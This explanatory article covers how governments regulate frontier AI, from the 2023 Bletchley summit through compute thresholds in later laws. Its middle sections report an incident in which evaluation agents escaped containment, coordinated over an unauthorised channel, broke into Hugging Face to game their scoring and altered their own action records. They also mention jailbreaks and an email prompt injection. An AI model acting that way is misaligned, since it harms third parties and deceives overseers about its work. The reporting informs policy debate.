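# Regulating the most capable AI models: what "sensible regulation" could mean, from the 2023 AI Safety Summit onward

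## What did governments agree to at the 2023 AI Safety Summit?

Policy documents usually call the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, "frontier AI". People use these models for writing, programming, research and many other tasks. Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have argued over which models a law should cover, what it should require of the companies that build them, when to pass it, how much innovation to give up for it, how to treat models that anyone can download, and how closely states need to coordinate. Almost everyone in that argument can endorse "sensible regulation" because the phrase leaves all of these questions open.

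Much of the later debate goes back to the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre near London. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to build "risk-based policies" for frontier AI, but did not agree on what those policies should contain. Binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, as Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, an Associated Press story. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted governments to understand the technology before legislating.

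### The setting and the agenda

About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023): heads of government and ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society. The UK government had published five objectives on 4 September:

- a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
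- measures that individual organisations should take
- joint research, including on how to evaluate what models can do, and new standards
- a showcase of the good that safe AI could do around the world

The objective on collaboration included support for national and international "frameworks", but none of the five called for a law or a treaty.

The organisers deliberately limited the summit to frontier AI. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, focuses on two kinds of risk. The first is misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The second is loss of control, where an advanced system does not act on the values and intentions people meant it to have. Officials considered these risks urgent because much stronger models might arrive soon, and because even a model's developers could find its capabilities hard to predict. They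 left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to international bodies already working on AI, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

There was also a diplomatic reason. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that existing forums either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI governance or consisted of advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI.

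The narrow scope drew heavy criticism. Many civil society groups saw it as a capture of AI safety by corporate interests, Frank reported, and most of those in town met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, took up the complaint in a speech in London on the opening day. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" The organisers could not exclude such harms entirely. Many participants wanted them tackled with the same energy as frontier risks, and the final text opens with housing, employment, justice, privacy and bias before it turns to frontier risks.

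### What the Declaration commits a government to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also includes narrow systems, which do one kind of task, if they could have comparable harmful capabilities. A tool for designing proteins might qualify.

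The word "today's" makes the definition ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the definition covers every later model as good as GPT-4, a group that grows each year. If it means the time when the definition is applied, the definition covers only the few leading models at that time, and a model drops out once its rivals overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from July 2023, quotes another definition, under which a model must be close to or above the average of the most capable existing models and must also differ from them in scale, design or mix of capabilities. The Declaration sets no numerical threshold or test for disputed cases and names no authority to decide them. British officials wrote before the summit that they were still working out where the frontier lay.

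The governments affirmed that those who build frontier AI "have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. They also "encourage" developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. Neither statement carries a penalty, and the companies were not parties to the Declaration. In CSER's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk interpreted the responsible "actors" as including the governments of the countries where these companies are based. On that reading, the clause applies mostly to the United States and Britain, which host the vast majority of leading labs, according to Frank in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*.

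The Declaration then sets a two-part agenda. Governments would identify the risks they share and build a scientific understanding of them. They would also build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", which would include more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, safety-testing tools, and public-sector expertise. The Declaration is no more specific than this about what a policy should contain, and the countries recognise that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

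A government that joined therefore promised to keep cooperating, to help build the evidence, and to have some policy of its own. A state that required a licence for every large model would meet these terms, as would one that published a voluntary code. It is hard to think of a policy that would breach them, and no body exists to decide whether one does. The text uses the word "appropriate" nine times and the noun "regulation" once, in a list of matters that need to be addressed. Frank calls the text a "statement of intent", which seems right.

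Governments agreed more firmly on the risks of frontier models than on what to do about them. Even governments that agreed on little else, including China, accepted that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it, and that nobody fully understands what the models can do.

### Two meanings of "risk-based"

Risk-based regulation, in the general sense given in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), concentrates on the activities that pose the highest risk and so lightens the burden on the rest. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that the term can also mean that officials design the rules with risk-management tools, such as cost-benefit analysis. For AI, the more important ambiguity is whether a regulator measures risk by what people use a system for or by what a model can do.

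On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act, presenting it in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). The proposal sorted AI systems into tiers according to their use. It banned a few practices outright, such as "social scoring" by governments (eucrim, *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*). High-risk systems had to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Below those, some systems, such as chatbots, only had to be open with users. According to the European Parliament's summary, the vast majority of applications, including spam filters and video games, fell into the lowest tier, which the draft did not regulate.

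The rival approach regulates how models are developed. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes that a regulator define which ways of developing AI could produce a broadly capable model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and apply the rules to those before anyone has decided how the model will be used.

Under the 2021 proposal, a weak model that only screens job applicants is high-risk, however simple its workings, because people's livelihoods depend on the result. A powerful model with no fixed use belongs to no tier until someone turns it into a product. If an employer uses it to sort CVs, that application is high-risk; if a games studio uses it to write dialogue, hardly any rules apply. Regulation based on capability would instead exempt the screening tool, because it could not help anyone make a weapon, and require the powerful model's developer to test it before release, whatever customers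 later do with it.

Each approach misses a harm that the other covers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues for continuing to regulate AI by its use. General-purpose systems have no common purpose, so the only features shared by all their applications tend to be technical, such as model size or the computing power used in training, and these don't correspond to any particular application that worries people. This argument is good for hiring or credit but weaker for deliberate misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack with a general-purpose model will not register that use with a regulator.

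The Declaration leaves open whether regulation should be based on a model's capability or on categories of risk, so supporters of either approach could sign it without giving anything up. Its agenda concerns frontier models, which suggests capability, but it also allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk" that suit national circumstances, and the EU's tiers fit that description well.

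### The testing agreement of 2 November

On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller session and announced what he called a "landmark agreement" on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's results, names ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU. The companies it names are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a participant who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, credited the commitment to all twenty-eight governments, but the official list is the better guide.

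The participants agreed on the need to assess new models for harmful capabilities before and after release, especially capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety, or seriously harm society. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders carry out these evaluations. They would "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own capacity to test models. They also planned to share results where safe and to work towards common standards "in due course". According to the Chair's Summary, companies would support independent evaluation and testing of the next iteration of their models. Britain had just launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, and companies at the summit agreed to let it test theirs before release.

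Sunak valued the agreement because companies would no longer "mark their own homework", as he put it in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. This was a real change in who examines a model, but the statement includes nothing about what happens if the results are bad. Governments gained no power to delay a release, and no company promised to hold a model back. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the same press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

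China did not join the testing agreement, though it apparently took part in the summit's second day. The first press reports, including those by Kinnard and by Sandle, Coulter and colleagues of Reuters, said the Chinese delegation had missed that day altogether. A day later, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* corrected this. According to China's science ministry, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November, though he appeared in none of the public events and Britain had not acknowledged his presence. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, also places him in closed meetings that day. The ministry declined to explain why China had not backed the plan, and Sunak said only that he had got what he wanted, which was China's engagement and its name on the Declaration.

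### The eight "more ambitious policies"

The UK government listed eight stronger ideas that came up at the summit in the Chair's Summary, as "more ambitious policies" for later summits to take up. The list is useful for judging what states have done since.

| | Policy | Standing at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing in due course, and set common international safety standards | "Multiple participants" suggested the legal footing; participants agreed on the need for standards |
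| 2 | Presume models dangerous until someone proves them safe, in certain circumstances | Suggested |
| 3 | Give governments a role in testing early in a model's training, as well as before and after release | Suggested |
| 4 | Set limits on how often a model may "fail or surprise" | Offered as something governments could do |
| 5 | Test models in deployment too, with an infallible off-switch for uses such as critical infrastructure | Discussed |
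| 6 | Weigh the risks of open-source models against their benefits for innovation and transparency | Debated |
| 7 | Act against the use of models to interfere in elections | Raised by several attendees |
| 8 | Spread the benefits of AI widely and shield people from its harms | Discussed |

Governments agreed only on the need for common standards, but there was also some support for giving them a legal footing. A roundtable on the first day, chaired by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". The UK government published the roundtable's conclusions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), although it had no plans for specific AI legislation at the time and noted that the conclusions were not UK policy.

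Presuming that a model is dangerous until someone has shown it to be safe would be the biggest change. Under the testing agreement, evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, and the company releases the model unless it decides otherwise. Under a presumption of danger, the company could not release the model without that proof of safety. The Chair's Summary describes "gates" that a model would have to pass, either for the current generation of models or from some threshold of capability upwards. This is close to licensing, which was in the brief for the day-one roundtable on national policy but not in its published conclusions. The strictness of a gate would depend on what counted as proof. Participants in the testing session called effective evaluation "a complex technical challenge", so requiring full proof could have stopped every release above the threshold. A fixed set of tests, however,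 might have let through a model with dangers the tests did not cover.

Testing during training addresses a different weakness, which is that a check before release happens only after the developer has built the model. Participants also discussed tools to forecast a model's capabilities before training begins. The limit on failures comes from ordinary safety engineering and would need a way of counting failures that others could reproduce. Testing in deployment returns to judging risk by use, since the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in a power grid.

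Any rule that allows or restricts AI models based on their capability must specify the level at which it applies. Cuéllar, who attended the closed final session with Sunak, Harris and the heads of the leading laboratories, said the most daunting questions there included how to define such a threshold and how one country could verify that another was keeping its commitments.

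## Why regulate the most capable models separately from other AI?

A capability threshold is worth defining only if the models above it need rules that other AI does not. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and 23 co-authors argued that these models do. The co-authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. Anderljung and his co-authors considered rules on particular uses valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks, because a model can have unexpected dangerous capabilities, developers cannot reliably prevent harm from a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread quickly.

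This was largely a forecast. The co-authors thought regulators should assume that the next generation of models might threaten public safety on the scale they had in mind, though they did not think the models of 2023 could do so. They also left out narrow models, such as a program that searches for toxic compounds, although the Bletchley Declaration covers some of these. Someone who builds such a program intends the harm or at least foresees it, so more targeted laws can deal with these cases.

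### Capabilities that nobody expected

Developers usually train a language model to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text. As they add computing power, data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the model's average error tends to fall smoothly, but individual skills improve less regularly. Anderljung and colleagues cite solving arithmetic puzzles, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as skills that improved quite suddenly as models grew, although they acknowledge that other researchers dispute this.

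The argument holds even if capabilities don't jump suddenly, because a general-purpose model can attempt more tasks than any developer could test, and people keep making models more capable after release. They train them further on specialised data, connect them to search engines and other tools, or find better ways to prompt them. Users found, for example, that telling a model to reason step by step could improve its answers considerably.

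Rules on specific uses of AI work well when the regulator knows which uses are dangerous and who is responsible for them. For example, a regulator can easily find a hospital that buys a diagnostic system. But if nobody knows that a general-purpose model can break into computer networks, regulators have no reason to look for that use, and a criminal may be the first to discover it. The paper therefore proposes, among other things, that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release.

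Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has since measured this capability. It built a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

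The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also underestimated how quickly models were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. The trend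 is uncertain because only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them.

These results support a modest version of the claim. Even specialists with early access to the models could not predict the pace, and their finding about one version of a model did not hold for the next. But AISI had tracked the capability since 2023 and found it because it was testing for it. These results can't show how many dangerous capabilities exist that nobody tests for.

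### A dangerous capability is not yet a harm

The paper's first example of a dangerous capability is enabling a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon. Leading models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to plan and troubleshoot experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this ability helps a beginner in a real laboratory.

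In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working without guidance on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

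The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people in either group finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with access to the models did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that the models probably gave a modest benefit, though possibly none, and that a very large benefit is unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. The researchers warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

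The two kinds of test probably differ because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas a person still has to grow the cells in a laboratory. A regulator who relied on written biology tests might have classed the mid-2025 models as dangerous because of an effect that a trial of 153 people could not distinguish from zero. On this evidence, the case for regulating by capability is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology.

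### Models that do not stay within bounds

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of an email that looks harmless to its recipient but instructs the recipient's AI assistant to send out private data. Both problems arise because nobody knows how to specify exactly what a model should do and then make sure it does that. Rules on how AI is used help little here, because they bind the bank or hospital that deploys a model but not the criminal who tricks it.

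The most serious test of this claim came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its own cybersecurity evaluation on a large number of AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July in a statement headed *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*.

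Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a channel they were not supposed to have and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had already found a way to answer the test without solving its problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could get those answers accepted, and some altered the records of their own actions. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

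The incident is evidence for the underlying claim that developers cannot reliably control what capable models do. It is little evidence of how well the safeguards on public products hold, because the agents were running without the same kind of safeguards. It also shows a gap in use-based rules that the paper's account of deployed models does not cover. The attack harmed Hugging Face even though the model that led it was a research prototype used only inside OpenAI, with no product, customer or regulated sector involved.

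### How quickly capabilities spread

In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to build but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. Capabilities can spread when a developer publishes a model, a rival reproduces it, or someone steals it. Anderljung and colleagues collected five examples but did not claim they were typical.

| Original model | What followed | Time taken |
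|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia), which generates realistic faces | Nvidia published it, and fake social media accounts used its pictures later that year | Immediate |
| LLaMA (Meta), a language model | Users posted its parameters online, against Meta's terms | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Stanford researchers built Alpaca, an attempted imitation, for under $600 | About 3 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months |
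| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), which predicts protein structures | Other researchers published a similarly capable model, OpenFold | About 2 years |

Once a dangerous capability reaches criminals or hostile governments, bank or hospital regulators can do little about it. A rule for the original developer applies earlier, while one company still controls the model.

The examples are mixed evidence, however. Gopher came from one of the world's best-funded laboratories, so it shows that leading developers catch up with each other, not that criminals can get hold of such models. Alpaca was cheap partly because the Stanford team built it on LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train. In 2026, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI is also a leading developer. AISI says only that access to today's controlled capabilities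 "may diffuse over time".

Rapid spread is also a problem for the paper's proposal, which relies on only a few organisations being able to afford a frontier model. The co-authors concede that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate uses and defend against dangerous ones. Rapid spread is therefore a reason for early rules on developers only while the first developer has a meaningful lead. A separate dispute concerns how much it matters that some developers publish their models' parameters.

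### The argument for regulating uses

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the summit, opposed regulating AI research and development. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a discussion of a public call to suspend the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, he said he saw no point in it, though he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people". He compared the proposed pause to obscurantism. Shortly before Bletchley he told the Financial Times that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", as PYMNTS reported in *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He also suspected the companies calling for such regulation of wanting to hold back competitors.

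Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes technology from applications. A foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to many tasks, is technology, while a medical device that uses the model to deal with patients is an application. In *Keep Open Source Free* he argues for good rules on applications and says that rules on the technology would slow AI development unnecessarily. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2023), thought reckless deployment of some harmful applications and monopolistic behaviour by some model providers might need regulation. But he predicted that limits on a model's size or computing power would not "age well", and compared them to limits on the size of databases.

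The main reason for this position is that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it and for what. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also stress context in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. *Frontier AI Regulation* concedes that persuasive text is useful in a company's internal communications and harmful in a propaganda campaign, and that a developer often cannot know which it will be. This is why Anderljung and his co-authors consider safeguards inside the model insufficient on their own. Supporters of use-based rules conclude that the law should apply to the organisation that deploys the model, because that is where the context is known.

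For most uses of AI, such as hiring, they seem to be right. The biology trial also gives them some support, because making a virus takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a model's advice, and governments can control access to materials and equipment without regulating models. But they assume that an identifiable organisation uses the model and can be held to account. That assumption fails for secret misuse, and it failed in the break-in of July 2026, where the harm came from research and development.

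### Was the Hugging Face break-in an engineering failure?

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about incidents of this kind and that they were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

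Much of what OpenAI reported fits this view. Its monitoring did not alert the staff running the test, and it admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has since strengthened both its monitoring and the isolation of models under test. LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked is harder to accept. The agents did pursue a high score, but OpenAI had not asked them to break into another company or falsify records, and it said their behaviour was unintended. Developers call this reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score in a way its trainers never intended.

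Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, interprets the incident very differently. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*, he describes it as a real-world case of the cheating and deception that researchers had already seen in controlled tests, and expects more if development continues on its current path. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", though the same newspaper's *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* examines how far such incidents support the stronger claim that AI systems may become hard to control. The evidence for that claim is limited. These agents were trying to score well on a test, some of whose problems may have been impossible, and the published findings don't suggest they had any larger aim.

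A regulator may not need to settle this. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, agrees with LeCun that the fault lies with the company. She considers it a category error to call an agent reckless, and treats deceptive behaviour in a test as evidence about the developer's precautions. But she disagrees with his 2023 position on regulating research. Companies chose how much to invest in containment and testing, so in her view the more preventable an accident was, the stronger the case for regulating them. She wants the law to require companies to test models before release and report incidents, hold them liable for foreseeable harm, and set enforceable conditions for releasing autonomous capabilities.

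### Present harms, and whether the two kinds of rule can coexist

In October 2023, civil society groups wrote to Sunak that the summit was neglecting the harms AI was already causing. Their complaint, like Harris's, holds even if frontier models are dangerous, because present harms may come from simple software that is many years old, which a rule for the newest models would not cover.

Anderljung and colleagues agree that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and they propose frontier rules in addition. The two kinds of rules fit together easily in law. An employer could have to check a hiring tool for bias while the developer of the underlying model has to test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Ng and Chollet also want some rules on applications, so people disagree less about those than the argument over the summit suggests.

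Rules for frontier models and rules for other AI can still compete for parliamentary time, money and the few officials who understand the technology. This was a reasonable worry at the Bletchley summit, given its narrow agenda. The argument that the two kinds of rule complement each other is convincing only if a government funds and enforces both.

People still disagree about whether the law should apply to a developer before there is a product. Under LeCun's 2023 distinction, the law would not cover a company's internal research, and ordinary security practice would have to prevent another break-in. Anderljung and his co-authors would regulate development itself, accepting that some of the models covered would turn out to be harmless. The Hugging Face incident favours them on this point, but it is one incident at one company, and rules on containing models during tests are easier to justify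 than restrictions on which models a company may train.

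## How can a law say which models it covers?

A law that covers models still in development needs a test that developers can apply early. A test of whether a model is dangerous would often come too late, because people may learn what it can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By then the model may already have caused harm or been stolen. Most legislators therefore chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can measure it in advance, and it tends to rise with a model's capabilities.

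### Why training compute became the test

Each adjustment of a model's parameters during training takes a roughly known number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Belfield estimates that training GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and training GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25 (a two followed by 25 zeros), or 10,000 times as many.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case for using training compute. Developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to plan their chips, data and budget anyway, and it is inexpensive to calculate. Cloud companies could help check it without seeing a customer's data or code, since they know how many chips the customer used and for how long. Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips cost about $7 million for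 a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for 10^26, leaving out staff and experiments. A high enough threshold would therefore exempt universities and most start-ups.

Governments also have some control over compute that they lack over ideas. Large training runs need data centres that officials can find and advanced chips whose sale they can restrict. For these reasons, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists detectability and excludability among the properties that make compute attractive to policymakers.

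More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable and so riskier. None of these three links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still consider it a hard measure to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods usually gets a worse model.

### Working out the number

For a standard language model, engineers often use a simple estimate:

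training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, which are about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the second total is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Such a threshold can be arbitrary, since a third more text would probably not turn a harmless model into a dangerous one.

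A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware used. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations would take roughly 5,300 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

If a law uses a compute threshold, someone has to decide which operations count toward it. After pre-training, the main training run, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason or refuse harmful requests. The EU AI Act's recital 111 counts this later training and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the later stages usually added about 1% to the compute, and about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. They also argue that recounting after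 every adjustment would be a burden.

That was in 2024. A year later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited industry observers who estimated that later training used 10 to 20% of total training compute and expected that share to grow. At 20%, the smaller model in the example would reach about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the EU's threshold, but it would stay below the threshold under Heim and Koessler's method.

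Ball and Ramakrishnan list more cases that a law would have to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so the developer may do some of the work twice. A developer may try a new technique that achieves nothing. Future models might keep learning after release, so it would be unclear when training ends. A legislature could answer these questions, but if each American state answered them differently, a model might fall under the law in one state but not in another.

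### The tests that governments have adopted

The main laws use similar numbers in different ways. The table leaves out the duties that follow once a law covers a model.

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | None |
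| EU AI Act (these rules apply from August 2025) | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the developer can contest; the European Commission can also designate models | None |
| California, SB 53 (signed September 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | More than $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates, for the fuller set of duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (takes effect January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
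| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | At least 10^26 FLOP, a figure set by decree, with further criteria on how advanced and risky the system is | None for the safety duties |

By August 2026 three American states, the third being Illinois, had laws requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission that, exceptionally, it does not. A model below that threshold can still count if it has comparable capabilities. In the American state laws, by contrast, the compute threshold alone determines whether a model is a frontier model, and the company's revenue then determines how much the developer must do.

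Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it measures danger poorly. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would fall below the $500 million threshold, however capable its model. Counting affiliates' revenue closes one loophole, since a small laboratory that belongs to a large technology company cannot use its own modest sales to avoid the law.

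California's legislature had earlier tried a cost test. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, though they admit this assumes cheap chips. At that price, the cost test would have put the effective threshold at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The threshold would also have risen every year without new legislation, because the computation that machine-learning chips deliver per dollar has been doubling roughly every two years.

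No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, according to Hooker (2024) in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Sara Hooker's employer had an interest in the outcome, since she then led Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. But she seems to be right. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that most supporters of SB 1047 described 10^26 as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4, and no research had found that models become especially dangerous at that point.

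### A fixed line catches more models each year

The compute used for frontier models has grown about four to five times a year, which means it grows tenfold in about 1.4 to 1.7 years. A compute threshold that only the largest models can reach today will therefore soon cover models that are well behind the leaders.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed a given training compute threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI and assumed that developers would spend 30 to 40% of it on training models for release. They then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Four models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, and about 30 had by April 2025. The table gives their median forecasts of the running total, with the 90% range in brackets.

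| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The predicted ranges are wide but may still be too narrow. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the predicted range, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their database also leaves out less prominent models, which probably makes the medians too low.

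The EU may end up regulating fewer or more models than these figures. Some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, and others may generate only images or video, which might not count as general-purpose. The Act may also apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model. Even so, a regulator staffed for the 30 models of early 2025 would probably be too small by 2028.

A law could instead set a threshold that changes as models advance. If it applied only to models within a factor of ten of the largest so far, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker proposes covering the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with tests of performance and specific risks. She compares this to how the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income so that it rises with wages.

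A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it stops covering a model once rivals overtake it, even if the model is still dangerous. One reading of the Bletchley Declaration's definition has the same problem. Hooker's version also makes planning harder for developers, who cannot know whether a model is in the top 10% until they know what everyone else has released.

It is unclear whether a fixed compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better training methods let developers get the same capabilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can train models above the threshold, and regulators may learn that the models just above it are harmless. Both are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that society may get better at withstanding attacks, so a capability that is dangerous today may matter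 less later.

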